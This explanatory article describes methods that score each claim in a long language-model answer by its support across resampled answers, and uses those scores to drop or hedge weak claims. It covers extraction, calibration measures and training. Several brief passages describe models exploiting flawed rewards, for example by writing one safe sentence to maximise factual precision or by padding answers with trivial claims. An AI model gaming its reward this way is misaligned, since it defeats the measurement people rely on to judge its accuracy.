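# Using agreement between sampled answers to omit or hedge uncertain claims in long-form text

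## Why a long answer needs a confidence for each claim

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution learned from a very large body of text. When a user asks for a biography, a medical explanation or an account of a legal case, the model produces long-form text, meaning a paragraph or more that makes many separate factual statements. Usually some of these are true and some are false, and the false ones, which researchers call hallucinations, read as smoothly as the true ones.

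One family of methods looks for doubtful statements using little more than the model's own output. These methods split an answer into atomic claims (short, self-contained statements of one fact each), sample more answers to the same prompt, and count how many support each claim. A developer can then drop weakly supported claims, make them vaguer, or add a hedge (words or a number that show how sure the model is).

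An invented case shows why the counting has to happen claim by claim. A user asks about an imaginary scientist and gets this: "Sunniva Tarvold (born 1871 in Bergen) was a Norwegian botanist. She studied mosses and trained in Copenhagen." Suppose that Tarvold's birth year was really 1868 and that she trained in Uppsala. Ten further answers from the same model might line up with the first one like this:

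| Atomic claim | Further answers that agree (of 10) | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Tarvold was Norwegian | 10 | yes |
| Tarvold was a botanist | 10 | yes |
| Tarvold studied mosses | 9 | yes |
| Tarvold trained in Copenhagen | 7 | no |
| Tarvold was born in Bergen | 6 | yes |
| Tarvold was born in 1871 | 2 | no |

If the user had asked only for the birth year, one confidence would have been enough. The model could answer "1871, but I'm about 20% sure", or decline, and the user would miss only an unreliable guess. But refusing to write the paragraph would leave out four true claims to avoid two false ones.

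A single confidence number for the whole paragraph doesn't help much either. "About two-thirds of this is right" would be accurate here, but the reader couldn't tell which third to distrust. If the number instead means the chance that everything in the answer is right, it falls as the answer gets longer. A biography with 35 claims, each independently 95% likely to be true, has only about a 17% chance of containing no errors, so even a very good long answer would look untrustworthy.

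Scoring each sentence is better than scoring the whole answer, but it is still too coarse. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found an average of 4.4 separate facts per sentence in ChatGPT's biographies, and 40% of the sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supports with facts that it doesn't.

### Sampling and agreement

Because the model draws its tokens at random, the same prompt gives different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers differ. Near zero, the model almost always takes the most likely token, and higher values make it choose less likely tokens more often. The extra answers are called resampled responses, and a claim's agreement score measures how much they support it, from 0 to 1. In the Tarvold table, the score is the count divided by ten, but other formulas are more elaborate.

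The reasoning behind the score is that if a model has learned a fact, it puts most of its probability on that fact, which then appears in nearly every sample. A guess tends to vary between samples, which might give 1871, 1865 and 1880. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) traces this variation to how models learn. Training on text heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to a continuation that appears in the data, so an uncertain model does best by spreading its probability over many possible answers. A reader has to compare several samples to see this spread, because each one gives a single year without hedging.

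The Copenhagen row is meant as an exception. A model that has learned an error, or a strong stereotype about where Scandinavian botanists trained, may repeat the same false claim in most or all of its samples. Agreement can't catch this kind of self-consistent error because it measures how consistently the model makes a claim, not whether the claim is true. The two go together often enough for agreement to be useful.

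The idea began with short answers in 2022, when Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google introduced self-consistency. This method has a model solve the same problem many times and takes the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. This is easy when the answers are numbers, because a program can compare them directly. Two biographies will almost never match word for word, so comparing them requires judging whether one passage supports a statement taken from the other.

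Potsawee Manakul and colleagues made that extension with SelfCheckGPT, a method they published in 2023. Min and colleagues tried a version that works on atomic facts. For each fact, a second model judges each resampled response separately on whether it supports the fact, and a majority vote decides. This version was worse at identifying unsupported facts than the same second model given Wikipedia passages, but it can run on topics without a trusted reference text because it doesn't need those passages.

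### Factual precision and the cost of checking it

To find out whether agreement tracks truth, researchers need to know which claims are true. The measure that most of this work builds on is factual precision, the share of the claims in a response that are true by a chosen reference. FActScore computes it in two steps: extract the atomic facts from the response, then check each against a knowledge source, which in the original study was English Wikipedia. For a response $y$ with a list of atomic facts $A_y$ and a knowledge source $C$,

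$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a supported fact and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts that it answers. Tarvold's biography would score 4/6, or 67%.

This definition gives every fact equal weight, so a wrong birth year lowers the score as much as a wrong profession. It leaves refusals out of the average and doesn't reward a response for saying more, so a model could score 100% by writing one safe sentence per person (measures of recall exist to catch this). "Unsupported" also means only that Wikipedia doesn't support the fact. When Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 unsupported facts from ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people, they found support for 3. Mistakes in extracting the claims also add some noise.

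For the human version of the measure, three systems wrote biographies of 183 people. One group of annotators corrected a machine-made list of atomic facts for each biography. A second group marked each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant to the request, and irrelevant facts count against the score. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. These systems are old and their overall scores are out of date, but the variation within the scores is of more lasting interest. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure, and all three systems did significantly worse on facts that came later in a biography. A model's average error rate is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on a particular person, and even for one person the risk of error changes over the course of the biography.

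Human checking is slow because each biography contained 26 to 41 facts on average, depending on the system. Tian and colleagues estimated that a professional fact-checker needs about nine minutes per biography, and that checking 505 biographies costs about $2,000, or $4 each. That is affordable for a one-off evaluation but much less attractive for training data. The same team's biography dataset has 355 people with 10 responses each, which at those rates would take over 500 hours and cost around $14,000 to check. The work would also have to be repeated for each new model trained on its own answers.

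Min and colleagues also built an automatic checker, in which a language model reads retrieved Wikipedia passages and judges each fact. The best variant for each system came within two percentage points of the human score. But these scores are averages, in which opposite errors cancel out. The checker's verdicts on single facts are less reliable, which matters for any method that has to decide about single claims.

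### How often current models make unsupported claims

Factual errors in long answers have become rare on familiar topics. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HalluHard* that the GPT-5 family's error rate is as low as about 1% without web browsing on LongFact, a set of long-answer prompts about well-documented subjects. Their own benchmark is much harder. It has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and coding, each with two follow-up questions, and the model must cite sources for its factual claims. Without web search, the average failure rate was 53.8% for GPT-5.2 in thinking mode, 60.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 61.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. Search lowered the rate to 30.2% for Opus 4.5 and 38.2% for GPT-5.2.

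These figures probably overstate how much of the text is false. A claim fails if the cited source doesn't exist or doesn't contain what the model attributes to it, so a true statement with a bad citation counts as a failure. For coding, the benchmark counts whole responses instead of claims. On legal questions alone, the same three models without search failed on 33.5% to 46.0% of claims.

The models are also no newer than early 2026. OpenAI's launch post for a later model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 4.2% on an internal hallucination benchmark, compared with 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That suggests improvement, but a company's internal test doesn't give an error rate for biographies or medical explanations. A strong model without search probably now makes few errors on well-covered subjects but still makes many unsupported claims on specialised ones, especially when the prompt asks for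 detail.

Models don't reliably refuse when refusing would help. In a side experiment, Fan and colleagues asked short questions about artworks and research papers that were either invented or real but obscure. The models tended to decline when the item was invented, and struggled more with the obscure real ones. The researchers suggest that an obscure item leaves enough of a trace in the training data to make a guess worthwhile. The models also refused substantially more often on these short questions than in long open-ended answers, which is roughly the opposite of what a reader of long answers needs.

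### Measures for judging a confidence score

Once each claim has a confidence and a true-or-false label, we can evaluate the confidences with three standard measures. Two of them measure calibration, which is how closely confidence matches how often claims are true. Of the claims to which a well-calibrated model assigns 70% confidence, about 70% are true.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the claims into bins by confidence. In each bin it takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of claims that are true, and then it averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of claims:

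$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{share true}_b - \text{average confidence}_b\bigr|.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of claims in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. With two bins split at 0.5, the Tarvold biography has one claim in the lower bin (confidence 0.2, share true 0) and five in the upper (average confidence 0.84, share true 0.8). The ECE is $(1 \times 0.2 + 5 \times 0.04)/6$, or about 0.07, where 0 is perfect. The result depends somewhat on where the bins are split, which is a known problem when comparing studies.

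The Brier score is the average squared difference between each claim's confidence and its outcome, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false, and it can be computed without bins. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score most. In the example, the Copenhagen claim contributes 0.49 of the total squared difference of 0.70.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Tarvold's biography has eight pairs of a true and a false claim, and the true claim scores higher in all but one, Bergen against Copenhagen.

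The measures can disagree badly, as a comparison with one confidence for the whole biography shows:

| Confidence attached to the six claims | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each claim's own agreement score | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Two-thirds for every claim | 0 | 0.22 | 0.50 |

The blanket number is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help decide which claim to remove because it is the same for every claim. So a low ECE alone isn't good evidence that a method can find the false claims. AUROC is the more relevant measure for removing claims, while calibration also matters when adding a number or a "probably" to them.

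### Ways of training a model on such scores

A developer can use agreement scores each time the model answers, which requires generating extra samples, or use them once to build training data for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset.

Supervised fine-tuning uses a dataset of prompts, each paired with an example response. Training adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make those responses more probable. The examples could be biographies from which someone has already cut the weak claims.

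Reinforcement learning starts from responses that the model writes itself. A reward function $r(x, y)$ gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual objective, as Tian and colleagues set it out, is to maximise the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta\, d(x,y), \qquad d(x,y) = \log p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x),$$

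where $p_{\text{new}}$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, $p_{\text{old}}$ is the probability from a frozen copy made before training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the second term, a penalty for drifting away from the copy. The penalty is there because models exploit flaws in the reward. If the reward were factual precision alone, one safe sentence per person would be an excellent strategy.

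Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, gets at the same objective with less machinery. Its data are preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, one of them marked better. For a better response $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$, and with $d$ as above, the loss, which training tries to make small, is

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,d(x,y^+) - d(x,y^-)\,]\bigr),$$

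averaged over all pairs. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each $d$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable a response has become since training began, so the loss falls when the better response gains on the worse one. At the start both values of $d$ are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the better response and halves that of the worse, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss drops to about 0.626. There is no separate reward model to train, and no need to generate new responses along the way.

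The label in a preference pair applies to a whole response. If the better of two biographies has nine true claims and one false one, DPO raises the probability of all ten, and the model has to learn from many other pairs which kind of claim led to the preference.

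## Splitting a response into claims

A program needs a list of the claims in each response before it can compare responses claim by claim, or remove or hedge weak claims. A language model, called the extractor, usually writes this list. The agreement score is then calculated for the extractor's wording rather than the sentence the user reads, so a badly worded claim can get a score that is too high or too low for the original statement.

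### From one sentence to four claims

Suppose that Sunniva Tarvold's invented biography goes on, just after mentioning her training in Copenhagen:

> The brilliant young botanist then joined the museum in her home town, where she and Nils Aasen catalogued 400 mosses and published *Norske Moser* in 1903.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduced Claimify, an extraction method that would process this sentence in three stages. The first stage removes anything that can't be checked against evidence, here "brilliant" and probably "young".

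Next, Claimify replaces pronouns and vague references, a step called decontextualisation. "She" becomes Sunniva Tarvold, and "the museum in her home town" becomes the museum in Bergen, because the biography gave Bergen as her birthplace. Claimify also looks for wording with more than one meaning. It keeps an ambiguous sentence only if a group of readers would probably agree on one reading. Otherwise it discards the whole sentence, including the parts that are clear. For example, Tarvold and Aasen might have catalogued 400 mosses together or 400 each. Most readers would assume they catalogued the mosses together, so Claimify keeps the sentence.

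The last stage separates the facts:

1. Sunniva Tarvold joined the museum in Bergen.
2. Sunniva Tarvold and Nils Aasen catalogued 400 mosses at the museum in Bergen.
3. Sunniva Tarvold and Nils Aasen published *Norske Moser*.
4. *Norske Moser* appeared in 1903.

Even this careful list differs from the sentence. It omits the word "then", so it no longer shows that the museum job came after Copenhagen. It also depends on "home town" meaning Bergen, but only six of the ten further answers gave Bergen as Tarvold's birthplace. A sample that puts both her birth and her museum job in Trondheim fits the original sentence but contradicts the rewritten claim.

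Splitting has no natural stopping point. Claim 2 could become separate claims about the mosses, the number, the place and the co-worker. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York, which an extractor could split until it reaches "California exists". *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) reports an earlier comparison in which the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 32.9, depending on the method. With ten samples, that range means about 200 to 330 judgements of support per answer.

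### Sentences, entities, claims and triples

Written claims are the most common unit, but not the only one:

| Unit | What the end of the Tarvold sentence becomes |
|---|---|
| Sentence | The full sentence, with one score |
| Named entity | Nils Aasen; *Norske Moser*; 1903 |
| Written claim | "Sunniva Tarvold and Nils Aasen published *Norske Moser*"; "*Norske Moser* appeared in 1903" |
| Triple | (Tarvold, published, *Norske Moser*); (Aasen, published, *Norske Moser*); (*Norske Moser*, appeared in, 1903) |
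| Triple with qualifiers | (Tarvold, published, *Norske Moser*), with co-author: Nils Aasen and time: 1903 |

Sentences are coarser units than claims, but they don't require a claim extractor, and the training method ACPO works with them. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared the two across several models and datasets and found that scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences.

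Named entities (people, places, works, dates) are easy to find, and a program can turn each into a question, such as "When did *Norske Moser* appear?", and compare the answers. Tian and colleagues tried entities as an alternative to claims when building training data. Using entities misses statements that contain none, such as "she never married".

Triples have the form (subject, relation, object). They work well for "France is in Europe" but badly for a fact with conditions, such as France having 64.5 million people in 2026, excluding its overseas departments. RefChecker, a triple-based system from 2024, has to use a clumsy subject like "France's population of 64.5 million" to attach the date. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps the basic triple and attaches the conditions as qualifiers, so a checker can mark just the date as wrong. A triple with two qualifiers counts as three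 units, so a response with one wrong qualifier loses a third of the credit for that triple instead of all of it.

They compared TriQua with RefChecker and VeriScore, which writes claims as sentences. One model, Qwen3.5-397B, split 157 ChatGPT biographies and 200 GPT-4 answers to LongFact prompts. Two other runs of large language models then judged whether the source text entails each claim, meaning the claim must be true if the text is, and whether a reader could understand the claim on its own.

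On biographies, at least 99% of every method's claims passed the entailment test. The methods differed more on the LongFact answers, which contain more abstract material. TriQua's entailment rate there was 98.5% by one judge and 98.1% by the other, ahead of VeriScore (97.0% and 95.7%) and RefChecker (92.9% and 90.6%). More of VeriScore's claims could be understood on their own (98.0% and 96.8%, compared with 95.4% and 94.2% for TriQua). Liu and colleagues suggest that VeriScore sometimes achieves this by adding context that the source doesn't contain.

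The choice of claim structure makes little difference when estimating the overall factual precision of a biography. With the same Qwen model, TriQua's estimates differed from the human scores by 8.2 percentage points on average, RefChecker's by 8.5 and VeriScore's by 9.0. Qualifiers look more useful for removing or hedging a single detail, though Liu and colleagues tested them only against reference texts, not against resampled responses.

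### What extraction errors do to agreement scores

To see the effect of each error, suppose nine of ten further answers credit Tarvold and Aasen with *Norske Moser*, with three dating the book to 1903 and six to 1905. All ten answers give Tarvold a museum job, but only four place it in Bergen. A program keeps any claim that more than half of the samples support. With correct extraction, it would keep the authorship claim and drop the date and the Bergen museum.

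| Error | What the extractor returns | Support (of 10) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed claim | Nothing about the date | none | "1903" stays in the text with no score |
| Added claim | "*Norske Moser* appeared in 1905" | 6 | The program keeps a date that the answer never gave |
| Two facts in one | "Tarvold and Aasen published *Norske Moser* in 1903" | 3 | The book disappears along with its date |
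| Lost context | "Tarvold joined the museum" | 10 | Museums in other cities count as support for Bergen |
| Too much context | "Tarvold, a botanist born in 1871, published *Norske Moser* with Aasen" | 2 | The doubtful birth year removes the book |
| Duplicates | "Tarvold and Aasen published *Norske Moser*"; "*Norske Moser* is by Tarvold and Aasen" | 9 and 9 | One fact counts twice in any average |

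If the extractor misses a claim, such as a date, the effect depends on how the program edits the response. If the program deletes weak claims from the original text, the date stays because it was never scored. If the program writes a new answer from the remaining claims, the date is left out, along with any well-supported facts the extractor missed.

Metropolitansky and Larson measured how often this happens. They ran Claimify and three older extractors, VeriScore, SAFE and DnD, on 396 long answers from Microsoft's Copilot, using GPT-4o for all four. VeriScore and SAFE are fact-checking pipelines, and SAFE is a 2024 extension of the FActScore procedure. DnD splits text into claims and decontextualises them in a single prompt. A language model divided each sentence of the answers into small details, marked which were checkable, and judged which the extracted claims covered. The researchers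 agreed with 97% of its coverage labels in a sample of 80 sentences.

| Extractor | Claims entailed by the source | Checkable details covered | Uncheckable details left out | Verdict changes when context is restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 11.5% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 13.0% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 12.5% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 11.9% |

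*VeriScore* (2024) set out to extract only verifiable claims, because FActScore's extractor took everything and SAFE's later filter removed some claims that were worth checking. The claims it extracted were almost always faithful to the text, but as a side effect of this selectivity, it missed 44% of the checkable details. These gaps are acceptable for a rough factuality score but not for editing the answer, because nearly half of the details would never get a score. TriQua's evaluation rated VeriScore highly but didn't measure missing claims.

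#### When the extractor corrects the text

DnD has the opposite problem of adding claims. The source text didn't entail about one in nine of the claims it produced. Other samples often give these additions little support, so the program drops them harmlessly. The additions are dangerous when other samples do support them, because the program then keeps them.

An extractor can produce claims that aren't in the response by correcting a mistake in it. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) changed a year in each of 176 biographies of well-known people and had a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, split them into claims. When the instructions invited corrections, 108 of the 170 claims containing the original or altered year used the original, which was no longer in the text. With neutral instructions, only 4 of 186 did. Resampling is a poor way to find these substitutions,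 because the model recalls the same year each time. In an earlier run of Yen's experiment, SelfCheckGPT separated them from faithful claims no better than chance (AUROC 0.51).

Comparing each claim with the passage it came from works much better. An entailment model (a model that judges whether a text supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither) reached an AUROC of 0.998 at telling substituted years from copied ones. This was an easy test because the substituted years plainly differed from those in the passages. Still, the check takes only one judgement per claim, compared with ten for scoring the claim against ten samples, so there is little reason to skip it. The extractor's instructions should also forbid corrections.

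#### Too little context and too much

Lost context is harder to detect because the shortened claim can still follow from the text. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, a sentence calls a man named Miller the architect of an immigration policy. The claim "Miller has been described as an architect" follows from that sentence, but a search could confirm the claim with a page about someone who designs buildings.

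To measure the effect of missing context, they had a model write a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, searched for evidence on both versions, and compared the verdicts. The last column of the table gives the results with Google Search. Roughly one claim in eight got a different verdict with the added context, whichever extractor had written it. Some of those changes may come from the search or the checker, but the verdicts on many claims still depend on how the claims are worded.

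Adding too much context to a claim makes it hard to verify, as Gunjal and Durrett argued in 2024. Their example is an answer about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson that credits her with a medal at the European Athletics Championships. If the claim omits "footballer", evidence about another Ann Jansson could confirm it. If it also includes her birthday and her club, hardly any document will confirm all of it. What they call a "molecular fact" adds just enough to identify what the claim is about, using the description that the most documents would support.

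They tested the risk of overloading on 812 claims, using generated articles that supported the main fact but not the added detail. Depending on how strictly the prompt limited additions, between 1.7% and 9.6% of claims were overloaded in a way that could hide where an error was, which can mean several per biography.

A second test covered 726 claims about people who share a name. Accuracy rose from 68.7% for bare atomic claims to 74.7% for molecular facts. A simpler prompt that added context more freely reached 76.2%, but its claims were longer and often overloaded. Molecular facts led to the right verdict on only 38.8% of unsupported claims, compared with 22.4% for bare claims, so most unsupported claims still passed.

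A claim probably needs less identifying detail for agreement scoring than for a web search. Ten answers to "Write a biography of Sunniva Tarvold" are normally all about her, so an unresolved "she" often does no harm. References such as "the museum", "the prize" or "that year" are riskier because they may refer to different things in different samples.

#### Duplicates, and how common errors are

Duplicates don't change the score of any one claim, but they distort averages and counts. Liu and colleagues give the example of a footballer who won two trophies with one club. TriQua attaches the club to both trophies and so counts it twice, unless a later step merges the copies. Merging lowered the average error of TriQua's precision estimates from 8.5 to 8.2 percentage points. Trivial claims also distort averages and counts, because every sample supports a claim like "1903 is a year". A model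 can inflate these figures by padding its answers with such claims.

These errors can be rare, even when counted together. In a manual check of 120 text segments from a veterinary question-answering system, *VetScore* (2026) reports problems in 11. Five splits slightly changed the meaning, three were incomplete, two left a reference unresolved, and one produced uninformative claims. None invented or omitted a fact. Correcting the 11 changed their scores by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 across all 120 segments. These are averages, though, and the program would still base its decision about each of the 11 segments on faulty claims.

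### Training a model to split text

Prompting a very large model for every answer is expensive, so some researchers train small extractors instead. They first need a way to grade a split automatically. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, uses three measures:

- Completeness is the probability, according to an entailment model, that the claims together cover the original text.
- Correctness is the share of claims that the original text supports.
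- Semantic entropy measures variety. The program groups claims that mean the same thing and computes $-\sum_C P(C)\log P(C)$, where $P(C)$ is the share of the claims in group $C$.

Four distinct claims have a semantic entropy of $\log 4$, or about 1.39. If two of them paraphrase each other, the entropy falls to about 1.04. The measure is not useful on its own, because irrelevant claims are also varied. Llama-3.2-3B had by far the highest semantic entropy in Huang's comparison, at 2.62, but only 10.8% of its claims were correct.

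Huang used the sum of the three measures as a reward for training extractors with 80 to 780 million parameters. The largest reached 99.0% correctness and 93.7% completeness, compared with 94.8% and 95.7% for the much larger Qwen3-32B. These results are less impressive than they look because the same scoring models supplied both the reward and the final grades, and the test texts contained only about 1.5 atomic claims each, so many needed no splitting. Supervised fine-tuning alone reached nearly the same correctness and completeness, and reinforcement learning mainly added variety.

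Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, grade the extractor partly by what happens afterwards. Their model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, writes out four steps for each sentence: find the checkable part, resolve references, note relations such as cause or time order, and then write the claims. It first learns from 13,700 examples by a 405-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for correct formatting, for claims that another language model rates well against a checklist, and for helping a separate fact-checking model reach the right verdict. The last of these rewards is

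$$r = 1 - (\bar p - \ell)^2,$$

where $\bar p$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the checker gives to the claims, and $\ell$ is 1 if human annotators found the sentence supported and 0 if they didn't.

Across six test settings, the trained model averaged 71.8% on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives supported and unsupported texts equal weight. The same model with only a prompt averaged 69.2%, and the 405-billion-parameter model with that prompt averaged 71.1%. The trained model therefore scored slightly higher than a model fifty times its size, but all three averages are within 2.6 points of each other.

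A side experiment shows why the checklist is used. With no prior fine-tuning and rewards only for formatting and the checker's verdicts, the model learned to write fewer, coarser claims, 1.5 per sentence instead of 2.0. Its results improved on biographies similar to its training data but fell from 68.6% to 64.9% on FELM, a set of answers to general knowledge questions. Coarse claims also make it harder for a program to remove one detail and keep the rest.

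### When splitting hurts

Several studies find that checking a short text in one piece works better than splitting it. Huang compared seven fact-checking systems with and without the trained extractor, and using it lowered the accuracy of all seven, by 0.1 to 6.6 percentage points. With claims written by GPT-4, three improved, three got worse and one stayed the same. Liu and colleagues also got their best results on short claims without splitting them. One model scored 87.6% without splitting and 83.5% with TriQua, while a larger model scored 86.2% without splitting and 85.9% with TriQua.

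Much of the loss comes from how these tests combine the verdicts. A text counts as supported only if every claim in it passes. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, a true text split into four claims has about a 19% chance of failing. A program that decides on each claim separately doesn't have this problem, since a wrong rejection affects only that claim.

The evidence also has to match the claims. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised F1 on one dataset by about 6 points when each smaller claim had its own evidence. Splitting barely helped there when the claims shared the evidence for the whole text, and on another dataset it lowered F1 by nearly 7 points. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) builds on earlier findings that no way of splitting helps consistently across text lengths and checkers.

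Splitting too little also causes errors, which an overall score can hide. On long Copilot answers, Magomere and colleagues tested a system that produced fewer than two claims per answer. It recognised 94% of the supported answers but only 8% of the unsupported ones, because a false detail was hidden among many true ones. With their own extractor, which produced about 31 claims per answer, the checker recognised 50% of the unsupported answers but only 61% of the supported ones. The case for splitting is therefore much stronger for long answers that mix true and false details than the results on short claims suggest.

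### True claims that mislead together

A false paragraph can pass even perfect claim extraction and checking, because its meaning depends on more than the separate claims. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) showed this with people who share a name. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, but the birth year is that of a swimmer and the death year is that of an American football figure. Wikipedia supports both claims, so the paragraph gets a perfect FActScore even though it merges two men into one.

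Chiang and Lee's corrected measure, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person and checks each group against a single person's Wikipedia page. Annotators applied both this and the ordinary measure to 100 biographies from each of three models, which had been given search results that could cover several people with the same name. Switching to D-FActScore lowered Llama-2-13B-chat's score from 94.8% to 78.4%, Tulu's from 91.9% to 83.2%, and ChatGPT's from 98.3% to 92.1%. Llama therefore scored higher than Tulu on the ordinary measure but lower on the corrected one. These models are old, so we can infer little about current ones from the size of the gap, but any method that checks claims independently can miss the same error, in which a response combines true claims about different people as if they were one person.

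Filtering by agreement score can also combine claims about two different people. If six of ten samples describe a swimmer and four describe a football figure with the same name, a program that keeps claims with support of 0.4 or more would keep both the swimmer's birth and the football figure's death.

The order of events can mislead in the same way. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) took summaries of books and television episodes, split them into events, and had a language model retell the events in a different order. In their example, Mike's violence comes before his break-up with Amy and her outing with another man. The retelling puts the outing first, so the outing seems to have provoked the violence.

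On 1,303 such cases, FActScore did no better than chance at distinguishing honest summaries from misleading ones (AUROC 0.50). Methods that checked whole sentences scored 0.52 to 0.57, and GPT-4o-mini, reading the full text at once, scored 0.64. A stronger model would probably do better, but it wouldn't fix the claim-by-claim check, because the list of claims no longer contains the order of events, just as "then" disappeared from Tarvold's list. Zheng and colleagues improved on existing claim-by-claim methods by more than 8 points by also checking the sequence of events. Claim-by-claim checks can also miss invented causes. Chiang and Lee point out that Mount Fuji's height and Tokyo's population can both be correct in a sentence that wrongly presents one as the explanation for the other.

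Removing claims can also make a paragraph misleading when the original wasn't. Suppose Tarvold's biography says that a rival accused her of plagiarism in 1904 and that an inquiry cleared her in 1905. If eight samples mention the accusation and only four mention the inquiry, a program that requires majority support will keep the accusation but delete the inquiry that cleared her. A safer program would keep or drop such linked claims together, and would compare the edited paragraph with the original before showing it to anyone.

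## Scoring a claim by its support in other samples

After an extractor has listed the claims in an answer, a program can compare each claim with other answers from the same model. The basic procedure has three steps:

1. Sample $K$ further responses to the same prompt. Researchers usually generate the answer under test at temperature 0 and the further responses at temperature 1.
2. Have an entailment model judge whether each sampled response supports the claim, contradicts it or is silent about it.
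3. Combine the $K$ verdicts into an agreement score.

Studies typically use 5 to 20 samples, so each score is a rough estimate. If half of a model's possible responses would support a claim, on average five of ten samples will support it, but three or seven wouldn't be surprising. The claim's score would have a standard error of about 0.16 with ten samples and 0.11 with twenty.

### Three ways to count the verdicts

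Suppose that $S$ of the $K$ samples support a claim, $C$ contradict it, and the rest are silent. Researchers combine these numbers in three ways:

- The support rate, $S/K$, is the share of all samples that support the claim.
- Support when mentioned, $S/(S+C)$, leaves the silent samples out of the count.
- The non-contradiction rate, $1 - C/K$, is the share of samples that don't contradict the claim.

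The table applies all three to a biography of Ottilie Vrancken, an imaginary chemist, with ten samples.

| Claim about Vrancken | Supports / contradicts / silent | Support rate | Support when mentioned | Non-contradiction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her birth year | 9 / 1 / 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Her birthplace | 4 / 5 / 1 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Her profession | 10 / 0 / 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
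| An award | 1 / 0 / 9 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A teaching post | 6 / 1 / 3 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The formulas agree on her birth year and profession because no sample is silent about either. For the other claims, the support rate is never the highest of the three and the non-contradiction rate is never the lowest. The difference between these two rates equals the share of silent samples, which is 0.9 for the award. A program that keeps claims scoring at least 0.5 would delete the award if it used the support rate. With either of the other formulas, it would give the award the same score as her profession, which all ten samples confirm.

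### Why silence is hard to interpret

Nine samples might leave out the award for two different reasons. The model may have learned about the award, but a paragraph has room for only so many facts and rarely includes a minor medal. Or the model may have made the award up in one sample and been unlikely to repeat it in the others. The counts are 1/0/9 in both cases. Short answers mostly avoid this ambiguity, because nearly every answer to "When was Vrancken born?" either gives a year or declines to.

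A little algebra separates the two explanations. Let $m$ be the probability that a sample addresses the point at all, and $q$ the probability that it agrees with the claim when it does. With many samples,

- the support rate approaches $mq$,
- support when mentioned approaches $q$, and
- the non-contradiction rate approaches $1 - m(1-q)$.

A developer who wants to know how sure the model is needs $q$. The support rate mixes $q$ with $m$, which depends on the answer's length and the fact's importance. Support when mentioned therefore seems the better choice, but its formula has two problems of its own.

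The obvious problem is lack of data. The award's perfect score rests on a single response, and if no sample had mentioned the award, the formula would divide zero by zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a correction for small counts, would help. It scores a claim as $(S+1)/(S+C+2)$, so the award would get 0.67 and the profession 0.92.

The other problem is that many false claims contradict nothing in the other samples. A person has only one birth year, so 1871 contradicts 1868, but a chemist can win any number of medals. If the model invents a different medal in every sample, an entailment model should find no contradictions among them, and each medal then gets a non-contradiction rate of 1.0. The same goes for invented publications, students and hobbies, and only the support rate gives any of these claims a low score.

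This may partly explain why the support rate separated true from false claims better than support when mentioned did on every model and dataset in the main comparison of *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024). *IUQ* (2026) starts with the support rate, questions the model about its claims, and adjusts each score for errors earlier in the response.

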